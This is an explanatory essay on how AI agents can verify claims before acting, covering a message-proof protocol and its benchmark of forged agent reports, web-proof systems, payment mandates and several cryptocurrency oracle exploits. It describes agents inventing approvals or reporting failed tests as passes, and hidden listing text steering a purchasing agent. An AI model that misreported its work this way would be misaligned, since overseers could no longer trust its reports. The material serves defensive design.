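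The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised a practical difficulty for reductionists. To confirm what Alice says, a listener might need to rely on Bill, and to confirm what Bill says, on Carly, so the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. People also don't have time to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology in person. Coady also argued that communication is possible only if a good many beliefs are true, so demanding first-hand confirmation of all testimony would undermine communication. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* holds that Coady misreads Hume. Shogenji, in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, defends reductionism against the charge of circularity and against the claim that listeners must presume truthfulness to understand speakers at all.

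Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, gives the most useful reply for designing an agent. She agrees that nobody can confirm that testimony as a whole is reliable without relying on testimony, but argues that nobody needs to. A listener only has to judge whether this speaker is trustworthy in making this statement, which requires the speaker to be sincere and competent on the subject. The listener may presume sincerity while staying alert for signs of deceit, and may presume competence on matters that people nearly always get right, such as what they had for breakfast or whether they have a headache. On subjects where people are often wrong, the listener needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

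This position has difficulties. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites psychological research suggesting that people are poor at detecting false statements, although other researchers disagree. This second objection is probably stronger for AI agents. Fricker expects listeners to detect insincerity from a speaker's tone and manner, which a typed message mostly hides. The models that Yang and colleagues tested often detected a contradiction but repeated the false answer anyway.

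The two camps are closer on the refund than this dispute suggests. Non-reductionists stop trusting a claim when there is a reason to doubt it, and a $120 refund is plausibly such a reason. Both camps can also accept the customer's word that the kettle is the blue model, since the customer can see it and gains nothing by lying. Fricker's distinction helps explain the questions on the designer's list. Asking who could know a fact tests competence, and asking who gains tests sincerity. An agent that can check the fact without relying on the claimant doesn't have to judge either.

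However, an agent can rely less than a shop assistant can on customers having been honest in the past, because it applies the same policy to everyone who writes in. Once people learn that it pays anyone who reports a broken kettle, the share of honest reports is likely to fall, so a retailer that accepts such reports has to keep checking a sample of them.

It should also store them as reports. PCM has a verdict for messages in which no claim failed but some rest only on the sender's word, and a receiver is supposed to treat the unproven part as testimony. The refund agent should write "customer reports that the kettle arrived broken" in its notes, rather than "kettle arrived broken", so that the next agent to read the file can tell that this is the customer's account.

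## Getting evidence the claimant did not write

When a customer reports a broken kettle, an agent should record this as the customer's report, not as fact, until someone other than the customer supplies evidence. More detail from the customer doesn't change this, and neither does a signature. The same rule applies when one agent reports to another. Software engineers already follow a version of it. Ghosh notes that the SLSA standards for software supply chains call for the record of a build to come from the platform that ran it, because an attacker may have compromised the build's own steps.

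The agent can get independent evidence in several ways, which differ in how much trust they require. Roughly from strongest to weakest, it can look the fact up, repeat the computation, or rely on a record in an independent log, a proof of what a website sent, or a third party's signed statement. The order has exceptions, since a careful inspector's signed report is stronger evidence than a lookup in a database that anyone can edit.

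### Looking it up or running it again

An agent that opens order 81 itself sees the record as it stands now, including any earlier refund that the claimant left out.

If the record is on a website, an agent that can open the page itself needs no further proof of what the page said. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, lets the agent confirm which server it has reached and detect any change to the data in transit. The agent still has to trust its fetching program, which an attacker may have compromised, and the people who keep the record.

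An agent that repeats a computation doesn't need to trust whoever did it first. If another agent says it wrote a file with certain contents, a receiver that has the file can compute its hash and check it against the claim. According to Ghosh, this is the only check in the protocol that fully rules out a later change, because the receiver hashes the file as it is now. Rerunning tests works similarly but takes longer, and the agent has to run them on the exact version it will deploy.

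To check a claim about a past event, such as whether Alice approved a refund, the agent needs a record that someone other than the claimant made at the time, because it can't rerun the event or compute the answer.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages works

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the October 2026 protocol behind the refund example, is a detailed design for such records. Before the sending agent uses a tool, a separate program called the signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision. The signer holds all the keys, and the operator runs it under a different user account or on a different machine, so the agent cannot sign anything itself or edit the records.

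The signer keeps its records in an append-only log, adding entries but never changing or removing them. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that lets a receiver check one record without seeing the others. The signer hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs the root together with the number of records.

To show that Alice's approval is in the log, the sender supplies the record and the few other hashes the receiver needs to compute the root. This is an *inclusion proof*. If the receiver's result matches the signed root, the record was in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different record that leads to the same root. The proofs stay short as the log grows. A proof needs at most four hashes for a log of nine records and about 20 for a log of a million.

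An inclusion proof doesn't show whether the agent supplied the record's content. PCM therefore puts every tool result in one of two tiers. For a T1 result, the agent ran the tool and reported what happened. For a T2 result, a separate program (the executor) ran the tool and reported to the signer over its own connection. The signer sets the tier according to who sent the report, so an agent can't turn a T1 result into a T2 result by writing "T2" in its report. To prove a claim, PCM accepts only T2 results and events, such as a person's approval, recorded by the signer or an outside observer.

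The receiver gives each claim one of three verdicts:

- *Proven* means that the evidence checks out and an independent record says what the claim says.
- *Unproven* means that the evidence is missing, comes only from the agent's own report, or is too ambiguous to decide.
- *Failed* means that the claim is malformed, the evidence doesn't check out, or the records don't support the claim.

The receiver rejects a whole message if any claim in it fails verification, but not if a claim is only unproven. An honest sender who lacks evidence can therefore still have a message accepted as testimony. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the receiver rejected none and marked all 60 as resting partly on the sender's word.

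With the first version of PCM, a sender can prove only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent connected to a certain host, or that the agent wrote a certain file. The sender can't use it to prove, for example, that a kettle arrived broken.

PCM handles permission separately from claims. When a person approves a request for authority, the signer issues a *grant*, a signed permission with explicit limits. If the person allows it, the agent can pass the grant on with the same or tighter limits. For example, an agent that may refund up to $200 on order 81 until six o'clock could let another agent refund up to $150 on that order until five. It could not raise the amount, extend the time or leave out the order number, because dropping a condition would widen the permission.

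The signer refuses to issue a wider grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain again in case the signer made a mistake. Ghosh simulated a faulty signer with 11 grants that it should have refused, and the receiver rejected all of them. Nobody can revoke a grant in this version, so the first grant in a chain lasts at most 24 hours.

### Testing PCM against 712 lies

To build the benchmark, Ghosh ran real tests, fetched pages from a local web server, wrote files and had people answer approval requests, all through PCM's software. Of the 926 messages, 712 are lies, which fall into 16 classes. Each message's label came from what had actually happened, never from a program that checks messages.

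In some of the lies, the sender misreports an event, for instance by inventing an approval or presenting a failed test as a pass. In others, the sender edits a record, reuses records from another agent's run, replays an old message, uses an expired grant, or writes a web address so that two programs read it differently.

The PCM receiver rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven. The 10 it accepted (1.4%) all cited stale evidence, either a passing test result that a later change had invalidated or the first of two writes to the same file. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence more than a few minutes old. For a fact that can change quickly, it should read the current state instead, ideally in the same step as the action.

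The table compares PCM with three of the six deployed protocols that Ghosh modelled. RFC 9421 is a standard for signing web requests, which Ghosh modelled with a check for repeated messages. SCITT is a standard for showing that a signed statement is in a log. AP2 is a protocol for signed payment approvals.

| What was false or forged | Lies | Accepted with RFC 9421 | Accepted with SCITT | Accepted with AP2 | Accepted with PCM |
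|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
| The evidence | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| The authority | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| The delivery (replays) | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| The encoding | 96 | 96 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| The message as a whole | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, but the evidence was stale | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

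SCITT caught many forged records, but it has no rule that ties a claim to a particular record, so a sender could cite a genuine record for a claim that the record didn't support. All three protocols together still let through 365 lies (51.3%). The AP2 figure is probably too low, because the model rejected some lies only for lack of data that a real message would carry, and Ghosh's best estimate is 553.

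The 1.4% needs some caution too. On the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. The benchmark exposed three faults, which Ghosh fixed before running a slightly larger version. One fault let a sender "prove" that it had contacted an address it had never reached, because the Mac running the test read 0127.0.0.1 as 127.0.0.1, while the PCM rules read it as 87.0.0.1. The receiver now treats such spellings as unproven. The score is limited evidence of how PCM would handle new kinds of lies, because Ghosh chose the 16 classes and had already made repairs based on the benchmark's results.

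PCM also missed the targets Ghosh had set in advance for lies and honest claims, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims with suitable evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such honest claims. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a web server that answered "404 not found", and PCM wrongly treated the error as a failure to connect. PCM met two other targets. It marked every claim that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages.

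Checking a message takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, around ten times its size without proof, and the sender may have to wait about a second for a signed root that covers its latest records. This overhead is negligible next to running a language model. Setting up the signer and executor, and routing tool calls through them, is likely to be the larger burden.

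The receiver still has to trust the signer to record events correctly, and someone who stole the signer's key could forge messages, grants and records. Outside witnesses can make a rewritten log easier to detect by countersigning a root only if it is consistent with the roots they saw earlier, but they do not countersign messages or grants. Even so, trusting the signer seems better than trusting the agent, because the signer is a small program that an operator can isolate and inspect, whereas the agent is a language model that reads text from strangers.

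### Proving what a website sent

Sometimes the evidence is on a website that only the claimant can log in to. Suppose the customer's card has expired, so they ask for the refund to go to a bank account instead. The retailer wants to know whose account it is. The bank's website would show this, but the retailer can't log in, and a screenshot is easy to fake.

A recording of the customer's TLS connection is no better, because the customer's computer and the bank's server share a secret key, which the customer could use to forge a recording of any reply from the bank. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) concludes that a third party has to take part in the connection live, because cryptography applied later can't make up for a missing witness. Engineers have built such witnesses in several ways.

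Town Crier uses trusted hardware as the witness, a protected part of a processor, such as Intel's SGX, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside. A program in the protected area handles the website's data and signs it with a key that stays there. The retailer then has to trust the hardware. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, pointed to attacks on such hardware and warned that one broken device could leak the whole session, including passwords. Using several devices would protect better against false data but not against leaks.

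DECO, an alternative designed by Zhang and colleagues, needs no special hardware or cooperation from the website. The customer's computer and a verifier run by the retailer open the connection to the bank together, using secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their secrets. Neither holds the whole key at this stage, so the customer cannot forge the bank's reply. The customer then commits to the encrypted reply, so that it can no longer be changed, and chooses what to reveal. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, lets the customer disclose the name and account number but hide the balance.

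A customer who reveals only part of a page can quote it out of context. They might present an account number from a list of people they have paid as their own. DECO guards against this by also proving where the text appears in the page's structure.

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Town Crier and DECO are now part of the Chainlink Runtime Environment, a commercial oracle product. The industry calls all such systems "zkTLS", which the survey describes as a misnomer for the hardware-based ones because they use no zero-knowledge proofs.

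TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, offers an MPC mode, which uses a joint connection like DECO's, and since 2026 a faster proxy mode. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains that in the newer mode the verifier passes encrypted traffic between the customer and the bank and keeps a copy that it can't read. The customer then proves in zero knowledge that the revealed text matches that traffic. The weak point is the network between the verifier and the bank, where an attacker could redirect the connection to a fake server. Some websites also block connections from data centres, where the verifier would probably run.

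TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) timed both modes in May 2026 on simulated home and mobile networks, with a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte reply:

| Connection | MPC, installed program | MPC, browser | Proxy, installed program | Proxy, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 15.5 s | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 11.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 4.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |

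MPC mode is slower mostly because the customer's device first has to upload about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material. On a 5 Mbps connection, this upload alone takes about 52 seconds. Distance also adds time. On a fast connection with a 200-millisecond delay, MPC took 13.3 seconds and proxy mode took 6.2. Longer replies are slower too. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports that, in tests of the previous version, a typical ten-kilobyte reply took about 5 seconds in an installed program and 10 in a browser.

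For comparison, DECO in 2019 took 2.85 seconds to open the connection and 2.52 seconds for the query, plus 3 to 13 seconds for the zero-knowledge proofs in its sample applications. The tests differ too much to show a trend. Any of these times would be acceptable for a customer waiting on a refund, but they would be a problem for an agent that had to make thousands of such checks an hour.

A web proof is convincing only to the party that acted as the verifier, because the verifier and the customer could have invented the session together. If the party that needs convincing can't be online, a notary takes part in its place and signs a statement about the session, and everyone who relies on that statement has to trust the notary. A smart contract always needs a notary, since it cannot join a TLS connection. The retailer's agent doesn't need one, because the retailer can run the verifier itself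 while the customer is in the chat.

Notaries are still useful when many parties need the same evidence. *VET Your Agent* (2025) uses one to show which online services an agent actually used. The notary cannot read the traffic, but the design assumes the notary follows the protocol.

None of these systems proves that the website's information is correct. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server when they define DECO's security, and TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that a proof is only as good as the verifier's confidence in the source. If the bank has the wrong name on file, the customer can still produce a valid proof of that name.

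Websites also display text that their users typed. If the bank lets customers nickname their accounts, a dishonest customer could enter someone else's name as the nickname and prove that the bank's server sent it. The proof would be genuine, but the claimant would have written the evidence. A designer needs to know who can write to each field, as well as which website it came from.

### Signed statements and payment mandates

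A signed statement can still be useful, especially for events that no system recorded, but the agent relies almost entirely on whoever signed it. For example, a repair shop could sign a report that the kettle's handle broke from an impact. The agent would have to get the shop's public key from somewhere other than the customer and check that the report identifies this kettle. It would then know what the shop had concluded, though probably not whether the impact happened before delivery.

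Payment mandates are a more elaborate kind of signed statement, in which a user authorises an agent to buy something. Google published the best-known system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two documents: a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment.

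If the user is present, the merchant signs the final cart. A program that must not use a language model then shows the cart to the user and gets their approval for both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so nobody can use the payment approval for a different cart. If the user will be away, they approve limits in advance, and the approval includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates with its key, and the merchant and payment companies use ordinary code to check that the purchase is within the limits.

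Valid mandates show that the user, or a provider trusted to act for the user, approved this cart or limits that allow it. They also preserve the merchant's terms, which is useful in a dispute. They don't show that the purchase is what the user wanted. The agent builds the cart from catalogue text, tool results and messages from other agents, and the signatures don't protect any of this material. If a user lets an agent spend up to $60 on a kettle, and hidden text in a product listing steers the agent to a poor one for $59, every signature will still be valid.

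Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They could not find a complete public deployment, so they used their own testbed. The results therefore show that the attacks are feasible, but not how often they would succeed in practice.

Problems can also arise between steps that are each valid. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2, x402, MPP and ACP in Tamarin, a tool that searches a protocol's possible runs for one that breaks a stated rule. They checked, for instance, whether one credential could trigger several payments and whether the service delivered matched the one paid for. Their 86 test cases reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and revealed 40 new inconsistencies.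 They confirmed ten representative findings by other means, including working attacks on implementations. The protocols are at an early stage and their developers are still fixing them, but x402 alone reportedly handled over 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period.

Reuse is a particular concern when the user is away. To stop an agent from approving several purchases with one advance mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another purchase until it has received a rejection for the last one. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that only the agent applies is weak protection. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements include having the companies that check the mandates reject repeats and enforce any cumulative limit themselves.

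Mandates also cover only purchases. In Ghosh's benchmark, the AP2 model caught most of the lies about authority but none of the 450 about tests, hosts and files, because mandates contain no information about those. For the refund on order 81, mandates and receipts could show that the customer agreed to buy the kettle and paid $120 for it, which the retailer can already see in its order system. They would not show what condition the kettle was in when it arrived.

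## Protecting the path from the record to the agent

When the refund agent looks up order 81, its request usually passes through other programs, such as a connector, a proxy or a cached copy of the database, and any of them can change the answer. TLS protects data on its way from a server to the agent, but it doesn't help if someone has compromised or misconfigured that server. In 2026, faults like these cost three cryptocurrency services between $1.78 million and $292 million each.

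### How KelpDAO paid out for a deposit that never happened

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which people can hold on several blockchains. One blockchain can't read another, so moving tokens between them requires a *bridge*, where the owner locks tokens on one chain and a contract on the other releases the same number. KelpDAO's bridge relied on LayerZero, a company whose software carries messages between chains.

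With LayerZero, each application chooses one or more *verifiers*. A verifier watches the source chain, waits until a transaction is very unlikely to be reversed, and signs an attestation that it took place. The contract on the receiving chain acts once every required verifier has attested to the same message. KelpDAO required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

That verifier read the source chain through nodes that answer queries about the chain's contents. LayerZero ran two of these nodes, and outside providers ran others. In an incident report published on 18 May, LayerZero (2026) says that attackers tricked one of its developers into running malicious software in March, then used the developer's access to alter both of LayerZero's nodes. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant, which contributed to the report, attribute the attack to North Korea.

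According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), the altered nodes sent the false message to the verifier and correct data to every other network address, including those of LayerZero's monitoring tools. The monitoring therefore showed nothing unusual.

The outside providers still had the true record. On 18 April, the attackers flooded them with traffic until the verifier could no longer reach them, and LayerZero's software fell back on the two internal nodes. About an hour after the flood began, the verifier attested to a deposit of 116,500 rsETH. The contract on Ethereum released that amount, worth about $292 million. The security firm OpenZeppelin notes that the source chain, Unichain, had no matching transaction.

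Unichain's ledger was correct throughout. The attackers didn't steal the verifier's signing keys, and the receiving contract checked the signature properly. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped, because the verifier's data on how settled the deposit was came from the same two nodes.

The damage then spread to Aave, a lending service that had read its own state correctly. The attackers deposited 89,567 of the tokens there and borrowed $190 million against them. Aave's contracts had received real rsETH, but nothing backed it any more. OpenZeppelin estimates Aave's potential loss at $123 million to $230 million.

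### The dispute over the single verifier

The day after the theft, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for relying on one verifier against LayerZero's advice. KelpDAO replied that using one verifier was LayerZero's documented default. It added that LayerZero had never specifically recommended changing it in the communication channel the two teams had had open since January 2024, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*. In May, KelpDAO claimed that LayerZero staff had reviewed the setup in eight meetings over about two and a half years, as Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* reports.

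On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its poor communication and wrote that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. In its later incident report, LayerZero still listed KelpDAO's setting as a point of failure and added that KelpDAO had required two verifiers before reducing the number to one. Outsiders can inspect the settings on the blockchain, but they have only the two companies' accounts of what people said in the meetings, and both companies have a lot of money at stake.

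Both companies may be partly right. OpenZeppelin found that LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers, while its default reference materials included setups with only one. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that KelpDAO also cited an analysis in which 47% of about 2,665 active applications used a single verifier. With so many applications set up this way, an unsafe default seems a better explanation than one customer's carelessness. A second, independent verifier would probably have stopped the theft. So would a rule against signing while the outside providers were unreachable, but only LayerZero could have made that rule.

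LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that requires no other verifier, and it now needs matching answers from several nodes that differ in provider, hosting and location. LayerZero is also writing a second version of the verifier's software, so that two separate programs have to attest to each message. It is changing its default settings to require five verifiers where possible and never fewer than three. KelpDAO has announced that it is leaving for Chainlink, a competitor.

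### Ostium: a valid signature on a false price

Ostium is an exchange where traders bet on the prices of currencies, shares and commodities, and a shared pool of money pays the winners. Its contracts get prices from signed reports. According to Galaxy Research's *Ostium Left an Opening for Exploiters and $24m Went Out the Door*, the verifying contract checks that an authorised key signed the report, but not that the price is accurate.

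On 15 July 2026, an attacker submitted false Bitcoin prices and drained Ostium's pool. *The Ostium Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026) traces the largest transaction, which opened bets at a Bitcoin price of exactly $5,000 and closed them at about $60,000. This turned a deposit of about 1,000 USDC (a token worth roughly a dollar) into 11.86 million USDC. Early reports, such as The Block's *Ostium pauses trading after apparent $18 million vault exploit* (2026), put the total loss at about $18 million, but the final figure was $23.75 million.

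According to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), Ostium's post-mortem attributes the theft to unauthorised access to its off-chain systems and reports no evidence of a flaw in its contract code. Galaxy Research writes that the attacker held an authorised signing key and submitted a report dated in the future. Six days after the theft, QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly whether a key had leaked or someone had broken into a server. The signature was valid either way, so checking it could not have shown the contracts which had happened.

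The contracts followed their design, but QuillAudits points out that the design accepted a price from a single signer and did not limit how far that price could be from the market. Earlier audits were unlikely to reveal these weaknesses. Sawinyh found that one from 2024 excluded key custody and the surrounding infrastructure, and that one from 2025 covered only the trading engine. Someone reviewing an AI agent could make the same mistake by examining its prompt and payment code but not the servers that supply its data.

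### Moonwell: a correct number in the wrong unit

Moonwell, a service that lends cryptocurrency against collateral, lost money without anyone breaking in. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral in return. Moonwell accepts cbETH, a token issued by the exchange Coinbase, as collateral. In February 2026, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, Ethereum's currency. To get the price of cbETH in dollars, a program has to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ETH.

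On 15 February, Moonwell switched to a new price configuration that left out the multiplication. It valued cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200, according to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026). Automated traders repaid small debts and took large amounts of collateral, leaving Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt. Separately, about 181 borrowers lost a net $2.68 million, according to a summary of Moonwell's recovery proposal on MEXC.

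Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had co-written the code. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed the model later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and he faulted the project for not testing enough. That seems fair, since another mispriced asset had cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million three months earlier. Comparing the new price with the old one before the switch would have shown that the new price was nearly 2,000 times too low.

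The harm also continued after the first rush of trades. Rekt's *Moonwell* dates the switch to 6:01 p.m. UTC on 15 February, and Moonwell's recovery proposal covers liquidations up to 18 February. An operator needs a fast way to stop acting on a data source, even if changing the source takes a slower, more careful procedure.

### Rules for accepting a reading

The three losses suggest several checks a program can make before an agent acts on a reading. The table gives each check's likely effect.

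| Check | KelpDAO | Ostium | Moonwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare independent routes and refuse if they disagree | Would have exposed the missing deposit | Would have exposed the false price | Would have exposed the error, if the routes used different code |
| Never fall back on fewer sources | Would have prevented the attestation | No effect | No effect |
| Limit age and future dating | No effect | Would have blocked the future-dated report, but not a false one with a current date | No effect |
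| Check units and plausible range | Little effect | Would have rejected $5,000 | Would have rejected $1.12 |

**Independent routes.** Two routes to a record are independent only if no single password, company or piece of software can change both answers. LayerZero's internal nodes ran on separate clusters in different regions, but one developer's access was enough to alter both. If the verifier had used those two nodes and one outside provider, and had required two matching answers out of three, the two altered nodes would have met that requirement on their own. A designer should therefore count them as one source, and work out separately how many sources the decision needs.

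For the refund, checking order 81 through both the support tool and the order system's own interface adds little assurance if both read the same cached copy. A better second route would use different credentials and read from the original database.

Monitoring has to examine the answers the agent itself received. LayerZero is now developing a system that compares its verifier's view of a chain with the views of other observers. A simpler test is to repeat some of the agent's queries from a network address that the intermediary doesn't associate with the agent. This would have caught the altered nodes, although an attacker who expected the test might evade it.

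A disagreement between sources prevents harm only if it stops the action. In September 2026, attackers exploited a software bug to create about 4,000 unbacked bitcoin tokens on the Liquid network. Some nodes ran versions without the bug and rejected the transaction, but the payout of real bitcoin didn't depend on their agreement. The nodes involved in the payout accepted the transaction, according to Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network*.

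The index provider CF Benchmarks handles disagreement more cautiously. On 16 July 2026, prices on the exchanges behind one of its price indices diverged so far that its rules excluded all of the exchanges. CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) records that the company published no price.

If an agent refuses to act when two sources disagree or one is offline, anyone who can cause either problem can halt it. For a refund, a customer then usually waits for a person to review the case. A lending service that stops reading prices can't liquidate bad loans, so its losses may grow during the pause. The designer has to decide in advance what the agent should do without a reading, since doing nothing isn't always the safe choice.

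**A program should not silently fall back to fewer sources.** The attackers only had to make LayerZero's outside providers unreachable, not corrupt them. A rule that "all responding sources must agree" has the same weakness, because it is easiest to satisfy when only one source responds. The program should instead require a fixed number of independent answers and hold the action if it gets fewer. It should also alert someone, since an outage may be part of an attack.

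The same applies to the settings, because an attacker who can reduce the required number of sources from two to one needs to falsify only one reading. LayerZero recommends that applications set their requirements explicitly instead of relying on defaults, which can change. It also recommends that several people approve any change to an application's settings. An agent shouldn't be able to relax these settings itself.

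**Age and future dating.** Every reading should include the time when the source observed the fact. If the current time is *n* and the reading's time is *t*, the reading's age is *n* − *t*. A program that only requires the age to be at most 60 seconds will accept any reading dated in the future, because its age is negative. The program should instead check that −*s* ≤ *n* − *t* ≤ *A*, where *A* is the maximum age and *s* is a small allowance, perhaps a few seconds, for differences between clocks.

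The right value of *A* depends on how fast the fact can change. The refund agent can use a day-old copy of a customer's name, but it should read the list of earlier refunds immediately before paying. The timestamp must also show when the fact was originally observed, because a cache that stamps each copy with the current time makes old data look new.

The rule also needs a reliable clock. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #7* describes a flaw, disclosed in February 2026, in software that many blockchains use to agree on new blocks. The flaw let whoever proposed a block manipulate its timestamp. An agent should therefore take *n* from a clock that the data source can't set.

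**Units.** A number without a unit is easy to misread. If the order system stores $120 as 12,000 cents and the agent reads 12,000 as dollars, it could pay a hundred times too much. Keeping the unit with the number lets a program reject an amount in cents or ETH where it expects dollars.

A range check catches some of the remaining errors by comparing a value with a recent or independent one. Moonwell's price of $1.12 was 99.95% below the true value, so even a loose limit would have stopped it. The check works less well against an attacker who controls the reports. Suppose Bitcoin is at $60,000 and the exchange accepts any price within 10% of that. The attacker can open a bet at $54,000 and close it at $66,000, for a gain of 22%. If the exchange allows bets of 20 times the deposit, each round earns more than four times the deposit. With a 1% limit, each round still earns about 40% of the deposit,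 and the attacker can repeat it.

A tight limit also rejects real prices during a crash, when traders may need them most. Range checks are therefore best for catching accidents and crude fraud, while protecting against a thief with a signing key requires a second, independent source. Range checks also can't detect when someone has deliberately moved the real price.

### Light clients

A program can verify much of what a node returns by running a *light client*, a small program that checks a blockchain's own proofs without storing the whole chain or rerunning every transaction. LayerZero's April statement therefore goes too far when it calls reliance on nodes "a fundamental limitation of all offchain services".

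A light client keeps only the block headers, which are short summaries of each block. It starts from a header that its operator trusts. For each new header, it checks the evidence that the network accepted the block. In Bitcoin, this evidence is a large amount of computation. In Ethereum, it is a set of signatures from a changing committee of validators, the participants who put down deposits and vote on blocks.

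Each header contains a root hash that summarises the block's transactions or the chain's state. To read a record, the light client requests it from any node along with an inclusion proof, as in PCM, and checks the proof against this root. A dishonest node can't construct a valid proof of a deposit that isn't in the block, but it can refuse to answer or withhold the latest headers, so the age limit still matters.

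Storing and checking block headers takes little space or computation on an ordinary computer. A Bitcoin header is 80 bytes and a new one appears about every ten minutes, so a year of headers takes up about 4.2 megabytes. Checking another chain from inside a smart contract is more expensive, because many nodes repeat the work and the user pays a fee for it.

The delay in verifying state can be a bigger obstacle than the computation. Unichain publishes summaries of its state to Ethereum, and on chains of this kind others typically have about a week to challenge a summary. A bridge that waited for the challenge period to end would have been well protected against KelpDAO's false deposit, but few users want to wait a week for a transfer. A verifier's signature is much faster, which probably helps explain why so many bridges rely on one.

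The headers also need a reliable source. Stake DAO's *Votemarket Incident Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that runs on other chains and reads votes recorded on Ethereum. One contract stores Ethereum's block headers, and another checks proofs against them. If someone stored a false header, a proof of false votes could pass the check.

The checking code can also be faulty. In April 2026, an attacker combined four flaws in Hyperbridge, a bridge that relies on such proofs, to create a billion unbacked tokens. HubSec's *Hyperbridge ISMP Gateway Exploit* (2026) estimates that the attacker took only about $237,000. A light client replaces trust in a node with trust in a more complicated program. This is usually worthwhile if experts have examined the program thoroughly.

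A light client would not have protected Ostium or Moonwell, because it proves what a chain contains, not whether a signed price is true or in the right unit. It also can't verify an ordinary order database, which has no headers that a network has agreed on. The closest equivalent for a retailer is an append-only log with outside witnesses, like the one in PCM. Without such a log, the refund agent has to check order 81 through a second route and hold the payment if the two answers differ.

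## Testing whether the state itself can be staged

An agent can confirm a fact by two routes and still be misled if someone has made the fact true just for the check. Suppose the retailer matches other sellers' prices. A customer who paid $120 for a kettle asks for $100 back because a marketplace lists the same kettle at $20. The agent opens the page itself and finds the listing, and a second connection from another address shows the same price. But the listing belongs to the customer's friend, who posted it ten minutes ago and will delete it once the refund arrives.

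This is a *staged state*, one that the agent reads correctly but that someone created so that it would be read. The marketplace's record is accurate, so checking it more carefully doesn't help. The agent's protection has to come from how much money or effort staging takes, which a designer can calculate fairly precisely for market prices.

### What it costs to move a price

Many blockchain tokens trade through an *automated market maker*, a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and uses a formula to set the price between them. The price depends on how much of each token the pool holds, so a single trade in a small pool can move it a long way, as Werner, Perez and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2021). The best-known formula is the *constant product* rule. If the pool holds *x* ETH and *y* USDC, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged, apart from fees, and one ETH costs *y*/*x* USDC.

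A pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC has a price of $2,000 per ETH and a product of 2 billion. To double the price, an attacker has to buy ETH until *y*/*x* is 4,000 while the product stays at 2 billion. The pool then holds about 707 ETH and 2,828,000 USDC, so the attacker has paid in about $828,000 and received 293 ETH.

The final cost depends on who trades next. If the attacker immediately sells the 293 ETH back, the pool returns the $828,000 minus fees, which at 0.3% a trade come to at most about $5,000. But if other traders act first, they sell ETH into the pool at the inflated price until the price is back at $2,000. This is *arbitrage*, profiting from a difference in price between two markets. The attacker still has 293 ETH, now worth $586,000, and has lost about $243,000.

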